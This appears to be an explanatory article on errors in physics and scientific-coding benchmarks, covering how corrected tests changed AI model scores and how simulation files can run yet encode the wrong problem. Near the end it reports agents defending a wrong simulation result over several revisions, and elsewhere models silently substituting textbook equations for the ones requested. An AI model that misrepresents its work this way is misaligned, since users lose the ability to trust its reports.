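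Each sum runs over one of the three types of link between neighbouring spins, and the σ are Pauli matrices, for which a measurement gives +1 or −1. Many physicists instead use spin operators S = σ/2, for which it gives +1/2 or −1/2. Each term in the energy multiplies two of them:

$$S^x_iS^x_j=\tfrac12\sigma^x_i\cdot\tfrac12\sigma^x_j=\tfrac14\,\sigma^x_i\sigma^x_j .$$

An isolated link has a lowest energy of −1 in the first convention and −1/4 in the second. Every term shrinks by the same factor, so the energy of the whole lattice does too. A model that used S and made no mistakes would give a quarter of the energy in a reference solution based on σ. It would also get no credit for the two correct counts, because CritPt requires every part of an answer to match. The added formula specifies which convention to use but doesn't help with the calculation.

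#### CMT-Benchmark

The auditors found errors in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. They used the same LLM judge before and after, so a more lenient grader can't explain the rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score, and dropping one question can explain hardly any of it. The model must have solved most of the repaired questions. Even if it solved all 20 questions that needed no repair on every attempt, at least 22.8 of its 42.8 accepted answers were to the 29 repaired ones, a success rate of at least 78%.

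The repairs involve judgement, however. One question concerns the quantum Ising model, in which neighbouring spins tend to align while two magnetic fields act on them. The task is to identify which of four statements are true. The original reference solution was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol answered (a) and (b).

The auditor found problems with three of the statements. Statement (a) gives a critical field strength that is correct only for a one-dimensional chain, which the question did not specify. Statement (b), that the system changes phase at some field strength, is true only if the second field is zero. Statement (c), that the correlation between two spins decays exponentially with distance, is false as written because the second field gives all the spins a common tilt, which keeps them correlated at any distance. It becomes true after subtracting the effect of that tilt.

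The auditor clarified all three statements, which made (a), (b) and (c) the correct answer, and GPT-5.6-Sol then gave that answer. The repair is reasonable, but it wasn't the only one possible. If the auditor had left (c) as written, the correct answer would have been (a) and (b), the model's original answer.

#### CritPt

The auditors had to derive the solutions to CritPt themselves. They found benchmark errors in 21 of the 56 challenges they reviewed, repaired 19 of them and dropped the other two. On all 56 challenges in their original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol's answers agreed with the auditors' solutions in 82.6% of attempts. Repairing and dropping questions raised that only to 87.5%, so the high score doesn't depend on rewording, and the model usually interpreted ambiguous questions as the expert did.

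The result doesn't depend on the 14 challenges that the auditors left out, either. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all of them, it would have scored about 66% on the full set, twice the original 32.3%.

It is less clear how much of that gap is due to flaws in the benchmark. Artificial Analysis ran its tests without an agent harness, whereas Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol tools through Codex. Tools can matter a great deal on CritPt, as Zhu and colleagues found when they gave GPT-5 a code interpreter for the error-detection challenge. Wrong or ambiguous material must explain some of the 50-point difference between 32.3% and 82.6%, and tools probably explain some too, but outsiders can't separate the two effects because the solutions are private.

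The auditors took more care to form their own view on these two benchmarks than on the other four. They were asked to outline an approach to each problem before reading any reference solution. But only one auditor reviewed each problem, and auditors could use AI tools. If an auditor's AI tool and GPT-5.6-Sol made the same mistake, the audit would have counted the wrong answer as correct.

A separate set of corrections makes a large error of this kind less likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an internal version of CritPt in which experts corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%) for missing information, ambiguity or typos. The Yale team found defects in 38% of the challenges it reviewed. According to Ansari and colleagues, Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on Anthropic's version, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem with tools. Anthropic was testing its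 own model and used another Claude model as the judge, so this score alone would be weak evidence. The two teams' scores are also not directly comparable, because they used different models, questions and judges. But each group of experts found defects in about two-fifths of the challenges, and strong models scored close to 88% on both corrected versions.

Artificial Analysis lets models run code in an offline environment when it tests them on CritPt v2, the original team's revision of the benchmark. This removes one of the differences described above. Its overall index now uses only a hard subset of v2.

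Ansari and colleagues describe the corrected benchmarks as nearly saturated. This is fair for GPT-5.6-Sol, which solved over 90% of the questions on each benchmark at least once in four attempts, but weaker models still have plenty of room to improve. On the same 54 CritPt challenges, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 66.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6% without tools, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 28.2%. The description also applies only to well-posed questions with definite answers. When the same researchers tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents fully solved none of them.

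### The errors that remained

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions, including 19 from HLE-Physics. Most of the failures the auditors describe do not come from gaps in knowledge.

In some cases the model answered a related question instead of the one asked. One HLE-Physics problem is about vacuum diagrams, pictures that physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. Each diagram has a whole number called its symmetry factor, and the problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Physicists divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so reciprocals are common in these calculations.

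In others, the model applied a valid result to cases it doesn't cover. In a standard textbook problem, a projectile explodes in mid-air, and the centre of mass of the fragments follows the original path while they are all in flight. If they land at the same moment, the centre of mass lands where the intact projectile would have. In the HLE-Physics version, the fragments can land at different times. Once one fragment hits the ground, the ground pushes on it and the centre of mass leaves the original path. The model used the textbook argument in all four attempts.

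The model also overlooked cases that a question allowed. A CritPt challenge concerns two tiny particles, each held in place by a laser beam, that push on each other through the light they scatter. The strength of the push depends on their polarizabilities α₁ and α₂, which measure how strongly each particle responds to light. These can be complex numbers, because the response can lag behind the light wave. If θ is the combined phase of α₁ and α₂, *k* the wave number of the light and *d* the distance between the particles, one of the two requested coefficients is proportional to

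$$\operatorname{Re}\!\left[\alpha_1\alpha_2e^{ikd}\right]=|\alpha_1\alpha_2|\cos(kd+\theta).$$

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote α₁α₂ cos(*kd*), which is correct only if θ is zero. Otherwise the formula gives the wrong distances for the coefficient's sign changes. The auditors called this a model error because the question doesn't specify real polarizabilities. But the particles in the question are dielectric, and physicists often treat the polarizability of a transparent dielectric particle as real, so another reviewer could reasonably have decided that the question was missing an assumption.

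## Scientific code: when correct programs fail the tests

Some scientific tasks call for a program instead of a formula, for instance to follow the motion of thousands of molecules. Benchmarks grade such programs by running them on test cases. A test case is a set of inputs with a stored output, which normally comes from the reference solution, and the program passes if its own output is close enough to the stored one. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, has a function for this comparison. By default, it accepts a result *x* for a stored target *t* if

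$$|x-t|\le 10^{-8}+10^{-5}\,|t| .$$

The first number on the right is the absolute tolerance and the second is the relative tolerance.

Passing a test shows only that the program's output matches the stored output, within the test's tolerance, on the inputs tested. A failure counts against the program only if every correct program would pass, which is often not true in scientific computing.

### SciCode and its stalled scores

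*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) became a standard test of scientific programming. Scientists turned code from their own research into 80 problems, in fields from optics to ecology, and split them into 338 steps. Each step requires one Python function, and later functions can call earlier ones. A problem counts as solved only if every step passes. Half the problems have three steps or fewer, but the longest has 15. Evaluators score models on 65 problems and use the other 15 for development.

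Some tests compare the program's numbers with the reference solution's. Others check a known scientific result, such as the temperature at which a simple model of a magnet loses its magnetisation. At least two specialists and one scientist from another field reviewed each problem. The team then had GPT-4 attempt the steps and redesigned the tests that wrong code could pass.

The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.0% of the steps but solved 4.6% of the problems, or three of 65. With background notes written by the scientists, it solved 12.3%.

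By July 2026, the strongest models were passing about 60% of the steps on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, and progress seemed to have stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, traced much of this plateau to the benchmark. They found 263 defects in the 65 scored problems. One problem, about focusing a laser beam, had no unique answer, so they dropped it. They repaired and classified the other 262 defects:

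- 192 caused the tests to reject correct programs. These affected 58 of the remaining 64 problems.
- 8 made a test too lenient.
- 62 were neutral, such as spelling mistakes.

Of the 192, Hu and colleagues judged that 150 were visible only to someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics.

### How a test rejects correct code

Across all 262 defects, 177 needed specialist knowledge to detect:

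| Type of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified convention | 77 | The prompt leaves a sign open, but the test accepts only one |
| Wrong formula, label or stored answer | 33 | A sign error in a formula for rotations |
| Dependence on random numbers | 22 | The test expects one exact random sequence |
| Test that doesn't probe the science properly | 14 | All starting values are zero, which hides mistakes |
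| Tolerance too tight | 13 | The test demands more precision than rounding allows |
| Instructions contradict the stored answer | 9 | The text excludes a boundary that the answer includes |
| Stored answer that can't be reproduced | 9 | No standard method gives the stored beam profile |

In the terms used for the physics benchmarks, an unspecified convention is a benchmark error and an excessively tight tolerance is a grader error.

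A step on QR factorisation shows how a convention can decide the result. The task is to write a matrix A as a product QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Householder's method does this with a series of reflections, each of which clears the entries below the diagonal in one column. A small example has two correct answers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\4&11\end{pmatrix}
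=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-5&-10\\0&5\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-5&-10\\0&-5\end{pmatrix}.$$

After one reflection, the entry below the diagonal is zero, so a program can stop there and return the first answer. It can also apply a reflection to the last column, where there is nothing left to clear. This only reverses the signs of the last column of Q and the last diagonal entry of R, and the two changes cancel in the product QR.

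SciCode's prompt didn't specify when to stop applying reflections. The stored R ended in −1.498, so a program that stopped one reflection earlier returned +1.498 and failed. No reasonable tolerance would have accepted both values, because they differ by about 3. Hu and colleagues added the convention to the prompt. They could instead have had the test multiply Q by R and compare the product with A, which would have accepted both answers. They made that kind of change to the test for a step on separating mixed signals, where the order and signs of the recovered signals are arbitrary.

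Unspecified units and grids can also make correct programs fail. One prompt didn't specify whether to measure entropy in bits or natural units, and values in the two differ by a factor of ln 2, about 0.69. Another called for the energy profile of a semiconductor diode without fixing the points at which to calculate it, even though the test compared the whole list of values.

A correct Monte Carlo program, which estimates a quantity from many random samples, can fail a test that requires exact output. One test ran such a program for the helium atom and required an exact sequence of energies. Fixing the random seed makes a single program repeatable, but two correct programs may use the random numbers in a different order and so produce different energies. The corrected test checks that the average energy is within 0.05 hartree of helium's known ground-state energy, about −2.904 hartree.

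Rounding errors matter most when a calculation magnifies them. A common estimate of a second derivative divides a small difference by the square of the step size *h*. If *h* is 10⁻⁵, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 10⁻⁶. The expected answer stored in a helium test was dominated by such errors, so another correct program was unlikely to match it.

One test rejected programs for being too accurate. Programs had to compute the energy levels of an oscillator, whose lowest level is exactly 1.0 in the units used. The reference solution tried energies on a coarse grid and stored the first grid value above that level, about 1.0289. This rule wasn't in the prompt, so a program that refined its answer failed.

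The remaining 85 defects needed no specialist knowledge. Several prompts had lost part of a physical constant, and some function headers left out arguments that the description required. *AInsteinBench* (2025), which takes its tasks from six large scientific software projects, adds the names and arguments of new functions to the prompt so that an agent doesn't have to guess the names used in the tests.

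Tolerances can also be too loose. One step calculated how strongly a semiconductor absorbs light. Two of its three stored answers were zero and the third was around 10⁻²⁷, far below the absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸, so a program that always returned zero passed. Hu and colleagues label this defect in their log as one that rejects correct programs, but they describe a test that accepts wrong ones. Some defects they labelled neutral could have caused tests to reject correct programs, so the figure of 192 is approximate.

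### Scores before and after correction

Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions of the same 64 problems, mostly with one attempt per step. The models received the background notes in both cases.

| Model | Steps passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% → 98.3% | 23.4% → 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% → 95.1% | 20.3% → 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% → 89.5% | 23.4% → 81.2% |
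| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% → 89.9% | 26.6% → 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% → 89.2% | 21.9% → 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% → 84.3% | 15.6% → 70.3% |

The corrected version separates some models much better. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two problems to eight. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 are only one problem apart, at 59 and 58 of 64, because both are close to the maximum.

Tests that had rejected correct programs explain only part of the gain. To separate the causes, Hu and colleagues ran the corrected tests on the programs that models had written for the original prompts. GPT-5.5 then passed 200 steps, up from 160. When it wrote new programs for the corrected prompts, it passed 273. The corrected tests alone therefore account for 40 of the 113 extra steps, or 35%. For the other three models with comparable runs, the share was 20% to 27%.

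These shares understate how many of the old programs were correct. A QR program that stopped one reflection early still fails the corrected test, because the repair changed the prompt but kept the stored answer. Some function headers also changed, so old programs failed for reasons unrelated to science.

Another possible explanation is that the new prompts made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues maintain that their corrections preserve the scientific difficulty. This is convincing for a choice of sign or unit, but less so for some others. One step asks the program to find a peak in the spectrum of a simulated pattern, and the original wording left details such as "some reasonable tolerance threshold" to the programmer. The corrected prompt specifies how to divide the data, which library function to use and how close the peak must be. These details make the answer gradable, but a scientist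 would normally have to work them out. A second expert checked every repair, but all the reviewers were authors of the paper.

### From steps to whole problems

Because one failed step fails the whole problem, small changes in step accuracy can have large effects. If each step passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, a problem with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The 64 problems have 287 scored steps, or about 4.5 each, which gives these predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol:

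| Version | Steps passed | Predicted share of problems solved | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.2% | 0.582^4.5 ≈ 9% | 23.4% |
| Corrected | 98.3% | 0.983^4.5 ≈ 93% | 92.2% |

The first prediction is much too low, partly because the problems differ in length and short ones are far easier to complete. For example, a two-step problem and a seven-step problem also average 4.5 steps, but at 58.2% per step their chances of success are 34% and 2%, an average of 18%. Uneven lengths could therefore explain much of the gap.

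The other likely reason is that failures cluster, which leaves more problems fully solved for the same number of failed steps. A model that fails ten steps in one long problem fails only that problem, but it would fail ten problems if each of those steps were in a different one. SciCode's defects tended to cluster because its steps build on each other. In a problem about electromagnetic fields, for example, a sign error in one stored answer carried over into the next, and correcting it led Hu and colleagues to redesign tests across six later steps.

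On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed only five steps, each in a different problem, so the simple prediction works well. Fable 5 failed 30 steps, but they were in just 12 problems. If its failures were independent, it would be expected to solve about 61% of the problems, but it solved 81%. Differences in length may again contribute, but defects can't be the only cause of clustering, since Hu and colleagues had repaired the ones they found. A model that misunderstands a method will tend to fail several steps that depend on it.

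### What remains hard without expert notes

The high scores on the corrected version depend on the background notes, which often contain the necessary formulas. Without the notes, GPT-5.5's share of solved problems falls from 90.6% to 65.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 87.5% to 51.6%, though both models still pass more than 80% of the steps. Tian and colleagues considered the setting without notes more realistic.

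Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps that at least two of three models failed without the notes but passed with them. Some failures came from a missing fact, such as how much momentum light transfers when it scatters straight back. Others were small slips, such as halving a time step twice. A problem about particles held by laser beams needed a longer derivation, and the three models each reached a different formula for the system's energy.

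On a finite-element problem, all three models replaced the equations in the prompt with the textbook version without mentioning the change. The finite-element method divides a region into small pieces and solves an integrated form of the equations, called the weak form, over them. The prompt gave a non-standard weak form for a substance that spreads out while a flow carries it. The models used this form only when the notes repeated it at the step where they had to write the code.

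Following the text literally can also cause errors. The original notes for the same problem placed two of the points used for numerical integration at ±3/5, but the correct textbook values are ±√(3/5), or about ±0.775. An unusual formula can be a deliberate choice or a misprint, and ideally a model would point it out and ask which it is. SciCode can't give credit for that because its tests check only the program's output.

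### FEM-Bench

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) focuses on finite-element and related structural calculations at the level of a first graduate course. In each of its 33 tasks, the model writes one Python function without running it, and the grader compares the function's output with that of a reference solution. The strongest of the ten models tested were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. All three now have successors, so the scores reflect the models of late 2025.

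Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 tasks at least once in five attempts, and 26 in all five. Opus 4.5 was less consistent, solving 29 at least once but only 16 in all five. No model solved the remaining three tasks, all of which require a formula called the geometric stiffness matrix, which describes how the forces already acting in a beam change its resistance to bending. Compression, for example, makes a column easier to bend, and at a critical load the column buckles.

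FEM-Bench includes some tasks in several versions, with different amounts of ready-made code. For the calculation of the buckling load, this makes the missing piece easy to find:

| Code supplied | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the component functions | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only the geometric stiffness function | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

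Mohammadzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned the formula well enough. Gemini's version, for example, lacked some of the terms in the reference matrix. But they note that geometric stiffness formulas are less standardised and vary between reference works. As with SciCode's conventions, the test might therefore reject a valid alternative. Comparing the resulting buckling loads with known analytical results would help show whether a rejected matrix is valid.

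GPT-5 failed all five attempts at one of the easiest tasks, dividing a line into equal segments. Llama 4 Scout solved it in its single attempt, despite solving only six tasks overall. GPT-5 can almost certainly do the mathematics. A format mismatch is a plausible cause of the failures, because the grader reads only the first function in a response and rejects any import that the task doesn't list.

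FEM-Bench also asks models to write tests. A test earns credit only if it accepts the reference solution and rejects a set of deliberately wrong programs, such as one that swaps a beam's stiffness in two directions. SciCode's light-absorption test would have failed this requirement if the set had included a program that always returns zero. GPT-5 did best at writing tests, with an average of 73.8%. No model wrote a test for the buckling calculation that met both conditions, although nine of the ten had written a correct program for it when given all the component functions.

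## Simulations that run but solve a different problem

Intent fidelity requires a simulation file to encode the physical problem that was requested. This is stricter than requiring that the run finish and look plausible, which people may be tempted to accept as enough because they usually have no reference answer for a new simulation.

### One request, five files

MooseBench, Song and colleagues' benchmark for the MOOSE platform, includes a simple diffusion problem in which a substance spreads through a square with one-metre sides. Its diffusivity *D*, which measures how readily it spreads, is 0.1 m²/s. The concentration *c* stays at zero on the left side, while 1 mole per square metre enters through the right side every second. The top and bottom let nothing through. The square starts empty, and the simulation covers two seconds.

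A simulation file has to specify all of this. The governing equation determines how the concentration changes inside the square, and *D* is a coefficient in it. Boundary conditions fix what happens at the sides, and the initial condition fixes the starting state. The file also sets the time regime: a transient run follows the change over time, while a steady-state run goes straight to the final, unchanging state. Nothing varies from top to bottom here, so only the distance *x* from the left side matters:

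$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}=D\,\frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial x^2},\qquad c(0,t)=0,\qquad D\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\Big|_{x=1}=1,\qquad c(x,0)=0 .$$

These equations have an exact solution, and so do versions with a single mistake. After two seconds, the concentrations in moles per cubic metre are:

| File | Left side | Centre | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | 0 | 1.51 | 5.04 |
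| *D* = 1 instead of 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Concentration of 1 on the right, instead of an inflow of 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Steady state instead of transient | 0 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| No entry for the left side | 0.61 | 1.58 | 5.05 |

All five fields are smooth and rise from left to right, and a solver would compute any of them without difficulty. The mistake in the second row is easy to make because MOOSE's plain diffusion term has no coefficient, which is equivalent to setting *D* = 1.

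The mistake in the last row is hard to see. MOOSE seals any side that has no boundary condition entry, but after two seconds little of the substance has reached the right side, so the value there is off by only 0.2%. After 20 seconds it would be 23.3 instead of 9.9, because nothing can leave.

### What the usual checks leave open

Suppose an engineer runs the file with *D* = 1. It executes without error and converges, meaning that the solver's successive corrections shrink below a set tolerance. A finer mesh still gives 0.99 on the right, so the run also passes verification, which means the solver has solved the file's equations accurately. None of these checks shows that the file contains the requested diffusivity.

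Validation compares the equations with observations of the real system. A measurement might show that a diffusivity of 0.99 is wrong, but not whether the file departed from the request or the request itself was wrong. A file with perfect intent fidelity can still describe the real material badly.

*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reported an agent whose commands to the simulation package COMSOL executed 88% of the time. However, the agent produced valid results for only two of 15 problems, and the one closer to the correct answer was the software's default temperature of 20 °C.

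A simulation can also pass a conservation check and still solve the wrong problem. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a request to inject carbon dioxide underground at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. The generated files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection. They passed the mass-balance check because the stored carbon dioxide grew by the amount injected. The researchers then added checks that compare the rate and schedule in the file with the request.

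### Reading the equation off the file

MooseBench makes this comparison for whole physical problems. Its 220 requests are written without MOOSE's own vocabulary and cover seven areas, including heat conduction, flow through porous rock and the deformation of solids. The reference solution for each request is an input file that the researchers wrote or adapted from a public example.

Comparing two files line by line would not work, because many different files encode the same problem. Song and colleagues' verifier instead reconstructs the equation from each file. This is possible because a MOOSE file is assembled from objects that each add a known piece to the integrated equation, or weak form. For the diffusion problem, the weak form is

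$$\int_\Omega \psi\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}\,d\Omega+\int_\Omega \nabla\psi\cdot D\,\nabla c\;d\Omega-\int_{\text{right}}\psi\cdot 1\;d\Gamma=0 ,$$

where Ω is the square and ψ is a weighting function that is zero on the left side. One object adds the time derivative, a second adds the diffusion term, and a third adds the inflow on the right. A fourth fixes the concentration on the left.

The verifier looks up each object's contribution in a table. It traces every coefficient to its value, which may be elsewhere in the file, and records the boundary conditions, initial conditions and time regime. It then removes differences that have no physical effect. For instance, it adds together the two parts of a split diffusion term and ignores an explicit no-flow condition on a side that would be sealed anyway. Finally, it compares every item with its counterpart in the reference, and numbers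 must agree to one part in a million. The verifier uses neither a solver nor an LLM judge.

A check is satisfied if the two items agree, violated if they definitely differ, and unresolved if the verifier can't determine which, for example because a coefficient comes from a function it can't evaluate. A single violated check means the file violates the reference, and a file passes only if all its checks are satisfied. Of the five diffusion files, only the first would pass. The verifier would detect the missing entry on the left as easily as the wrong diffusivity, even though the missing entry barely changes the result on the right.

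Song and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the reference files in two ways:

- They made 962 rewrites that keep the physics, such as renaming a variable or reordering the file. The verdict never changed. A simpler program that compared the files object by object raised an alarm on 742 of them.
- They made 1,313 mutations that change the physics, such as doubling a coefficient or deleting a term. The verifier flagged 1,286 of these as violations. It left 9 unresolved, and it could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18. It accepted none.

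They also ran a sample of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 rewrites produced the same field as the original files, and 75 of the 80 mutations that allowed a comparison produced a different one. The verifier derives both the reference equation and the candidate's from the same table, so without these runs a mistake in the table could go unnoticed. The audit is less informative about unusual files, because each mutation changes one thing in an expert-written file, whereas a language model can depart from the reference in several ways at once.

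### How often the wrong problem ran

In the main experiment, three models each wrote one input file per request, without tools. A file counted as runnable if MOOSE finished normally, started solving before any error appeared, or ran for two seconds without an error.

| Model | Runnable, of 220 | All checks satisfied | Unresolved checks only | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
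| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |

Between 41% and 60% of the runnable files encoded a different problem from the reference. Among files that ran to completion, 39% to 56% did, so waiting for the solver to finish would have filtered out few of the errors. Only 14% to 27% of the 220 requests produced a file that both ran and satisfied every check.

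Of the 180 violating files, 104 had wrong coefficients and 83 had wrong boundary conditions; some had both. The prompt included instructions to copy every stated value exactly and never substitute 1.0. GPT-5.4's errors were mostly in coefficients, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more trouble with boundary conditions.

A violation could be harmless, so Song and colleagues also solved the files for 98 of the requests and compared the fields with those from the references. They defined the error as the size of the difference at fixed sample points divided by the size of the reference field. A field that is zero everywhere has an error of 1, and the reference field with its sign reversed has an error of 2.

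The median error was 1.93 for files that violated at least one check and about 0.00004 for files that satisfied every check. The error exceeded 1% in 56 of the 63 files with violations, compared with 6 of the 48 without. These counts exclude most of the 294 files because many runs failed, covered a different region or time span, or had no matching variables.

One exception was a violating file that rewrote an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion problem. The verifier didn't recognise the equivalence, so this was a false alarm. Two satisfying files were also exceptions, with errors of about 100%. They had intent fidelity because they encoded the right equations, but they failed verification because their meshes were too coarse to capture the layer, about 0.3 mm thick, where the solution changes. The meshes in their references were too coarse as well.

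After seeing early results, Song and colleagues stopped checking the starting guess in steady-state problems, because some files that the verifier had flagged for that guess gave the right solution. This change makes little difference to the conclusion. Under the original rule, 48% to 66% of runnable files would have been in violation, and 56 of 66 violating files would have had an error above 1%.

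The references are a bigger uncertainty. Song and colleagues found 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign in 34 of the 220 references, and corrected them before computing these results. Other mistakes may remain, as they did in the physics benchmarks until outside experts solved the problems again. Comparing fields wouldn't expose such a mistake, because a wrong reference file also produces a wrong reference field. The verifier also flags correct files that use different units or a mirror image of the geometry.

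### Newer models and agents with tools

In November 2026, Song and colleagues tested newer models, which wrote down the specification they intended to implement before writing the file. Of GPT-6 Sol's 143 runnable files, 97 (68%) violated the reference, compared with 40 of 133 (30%) for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Both models had reasoning effort set to "none", one attempt and no tools. Engineers who use a frontier model for difficult technical work would normally let it reason, read the documentation, run the file and revise it. The violation rates describe quick first drafts and can't be generalized to agents that reason and use tools.

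The evidence on agents is thinner, but it shows that the same kind of error can survive. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, document how a researcher new to MOOSE used Codex and Claude Code to simulate the growth of graphene from methane in a furnace. The gas enters at 300 K and heats up to 1,273 K, so its density falls about fourfold. The equation for the methane carried along by the gas has to include that density:

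$$\nabla\cdot(\rho\,\mathbf u\,Y)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\nabla\cdot(\mathbf u\,Y),$$

where ρ is the density, **u** the velocity and *Y* the share of methane in the gas by mass. Both agents used the version without ρ. The simulation converged, and methane fell to as little as 27% of its inlet value, which looked just like methane being used up by the reaction on the copper surface. A simple test can tell the two apart. With the reaction switched off, the methane should be nearly uniform, and any remaining drop must come from the transport equation.

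Two other errors remained after repeated prompting. The inlet velocity was 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s through 13 prompts. In another version, graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast, and the agent defended the result with physical arguments through three revisions. One beginner's project with GPT-5.4 and 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 can't establish how common such errors are, but it does show that an agent's explanation is poor evidence that a simulation is right.

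Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested agents more systematically on 17 finite-element programming tasks. Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 65.9% chance of solving a task in all three attempts when it wrote the code in one pass. Letting it run and revise the code raised that to 77.1%. The tasks specify the required mathematics in detail, so they leave less room for misreading than MooseBench's requests.

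Hamdi and colleagues also studied 249 agent runs that ended in wrong code, to find out why the agents' own checks had failed. In 28.5% of these runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code. An agent that has misunderstood a load, for instance, will write a test based on the same misunderstanding. When the researchers gave the testing to a separate agent, the chance of three successes in three attempts rose to 88.8%.

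Many of the checks were also too general to catch specific mistakes. Experts who read models' logs for *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark on tuning simulations with little compute, similarly found that models treated convergence as the only sign of success.

### When feedback makes a file worse

Song and colleagues tested whether the verifier also helps models fix the errors it finds. They provided no reference, since people using the verifier would not have one. Each model wrote a specification from the request, then an input file, and then had one chance to repair the file. In one version, they prompted the model to check the file against the request and the specification. In another, they gave it the verifier's report on how the file differed from the specification.

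Each file received an intent fidelity score, the weighted share of its checks that were satisfied. A missing time derivative carries a weight of 4.0 and a wrong coefficient only 0.7, so the diffusion file with *D* = 1 would still score about 0.96. The score measures how much of the problem's structure is right but gives little indication of the error in the solution.

For three of the seven models, the verifier's report led to significantly lower scores than the self-check. In the diffusion problem, for example, a model's specification might wrongly set the concentration on the right side to 1, while its file correctly sets an inflow of 1 because the model also had the original request. The report would then list the inflow as a violation, and if the model replaced it with the specified concentration, the concentration on the right would drop from 5.04 to 1.00.

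In most cases where the report made a file worse, the model had removed a supposed violation and thereby introduced a real one. This happened in 30 of 54 such cases for GPT-5.4 and 28 of 35 for GPT-5.4 mini. The self-check caused it in at most two cases per model, probably because a vague instruction to review the file prompts fewer edits. Running the files would not have revealed the damage, since slightly more of them ran after the report than after the self-check.

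To test the explanation, Song and colleagues corrected the specifications in three steps, using the references, and repeated the repairs each time. The table gives the intent fidelity scores at the start and after the last step:

| Model | Own specification: self-check | Own specification: report | Corrected specification: self-check | Corrected specification: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.826 | 0.864 |
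| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.664 | 0.711 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.763 | 0.715 | 0.780 | 0.792 |

With corrected specifications, the report beat the self-check for all three models, and its advantage grew at every step. This is good evidence that errors in the specifications caused the harm. However, the average quality of a model's specifications doesn't predict the effect. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications but was among the models the report hurt most, while GPT-6 Sol gained from the report even with its own specifications. The effect seems to depend on whether a particular error in the specification concerns something the file had right.

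The corrections came from the references, which an engineer with a new problem doesn't have. In practice, the engineer can instead read the specification before the verifier uses it. The specification is a list of terms, coefficients and boundary conditions. It is much shorter than an input file, and checking it requires understanding the physical problem but not MOOSE.

### Testing the behaviour instead of the file

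The verifier's approach only works with a simulator whose files state the equation piece by piece. FEniCS and FreeFEM resemble MOOSE in this way, but OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow, does not. A benchmark can instead test how the simulated system behaves.

*PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for three-dimensional scenes such as a cube sliding down a ramp. For each of 200 test requests, experts wrote one to three measurable conditions without seeing any program. One condition requires a ball's first rebound to reach 60% to 95% of the height it fell from. The benchmark reads such quantities directly from the physics engine, because a smooth video can hide impossible motion. The experts' own programs met 98.6% of the conditions.

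Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models tested, met 23.8% of the conditions. A program that doesn't run fails all its conditions, so crashes lower this figure. A separate set of checks, applied only to completed runs, tested whether they satisfied laws such as conservation of momentum to within 5%. Claude passed 35.3% of these checks. Xie and colleagues trained their own system on 1,000 similar examples, and it met 70.6% of the conditions and passed 81.4% of the conservation checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study is better evidence about how to test simulations than about what current models can do.

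It also shows that the choice of test can change a ranking. A smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned scored slightly below Claude on execution and appearance (35.4 points against 35.9) but met more of the physical conditions (28.9% against 23.8%).

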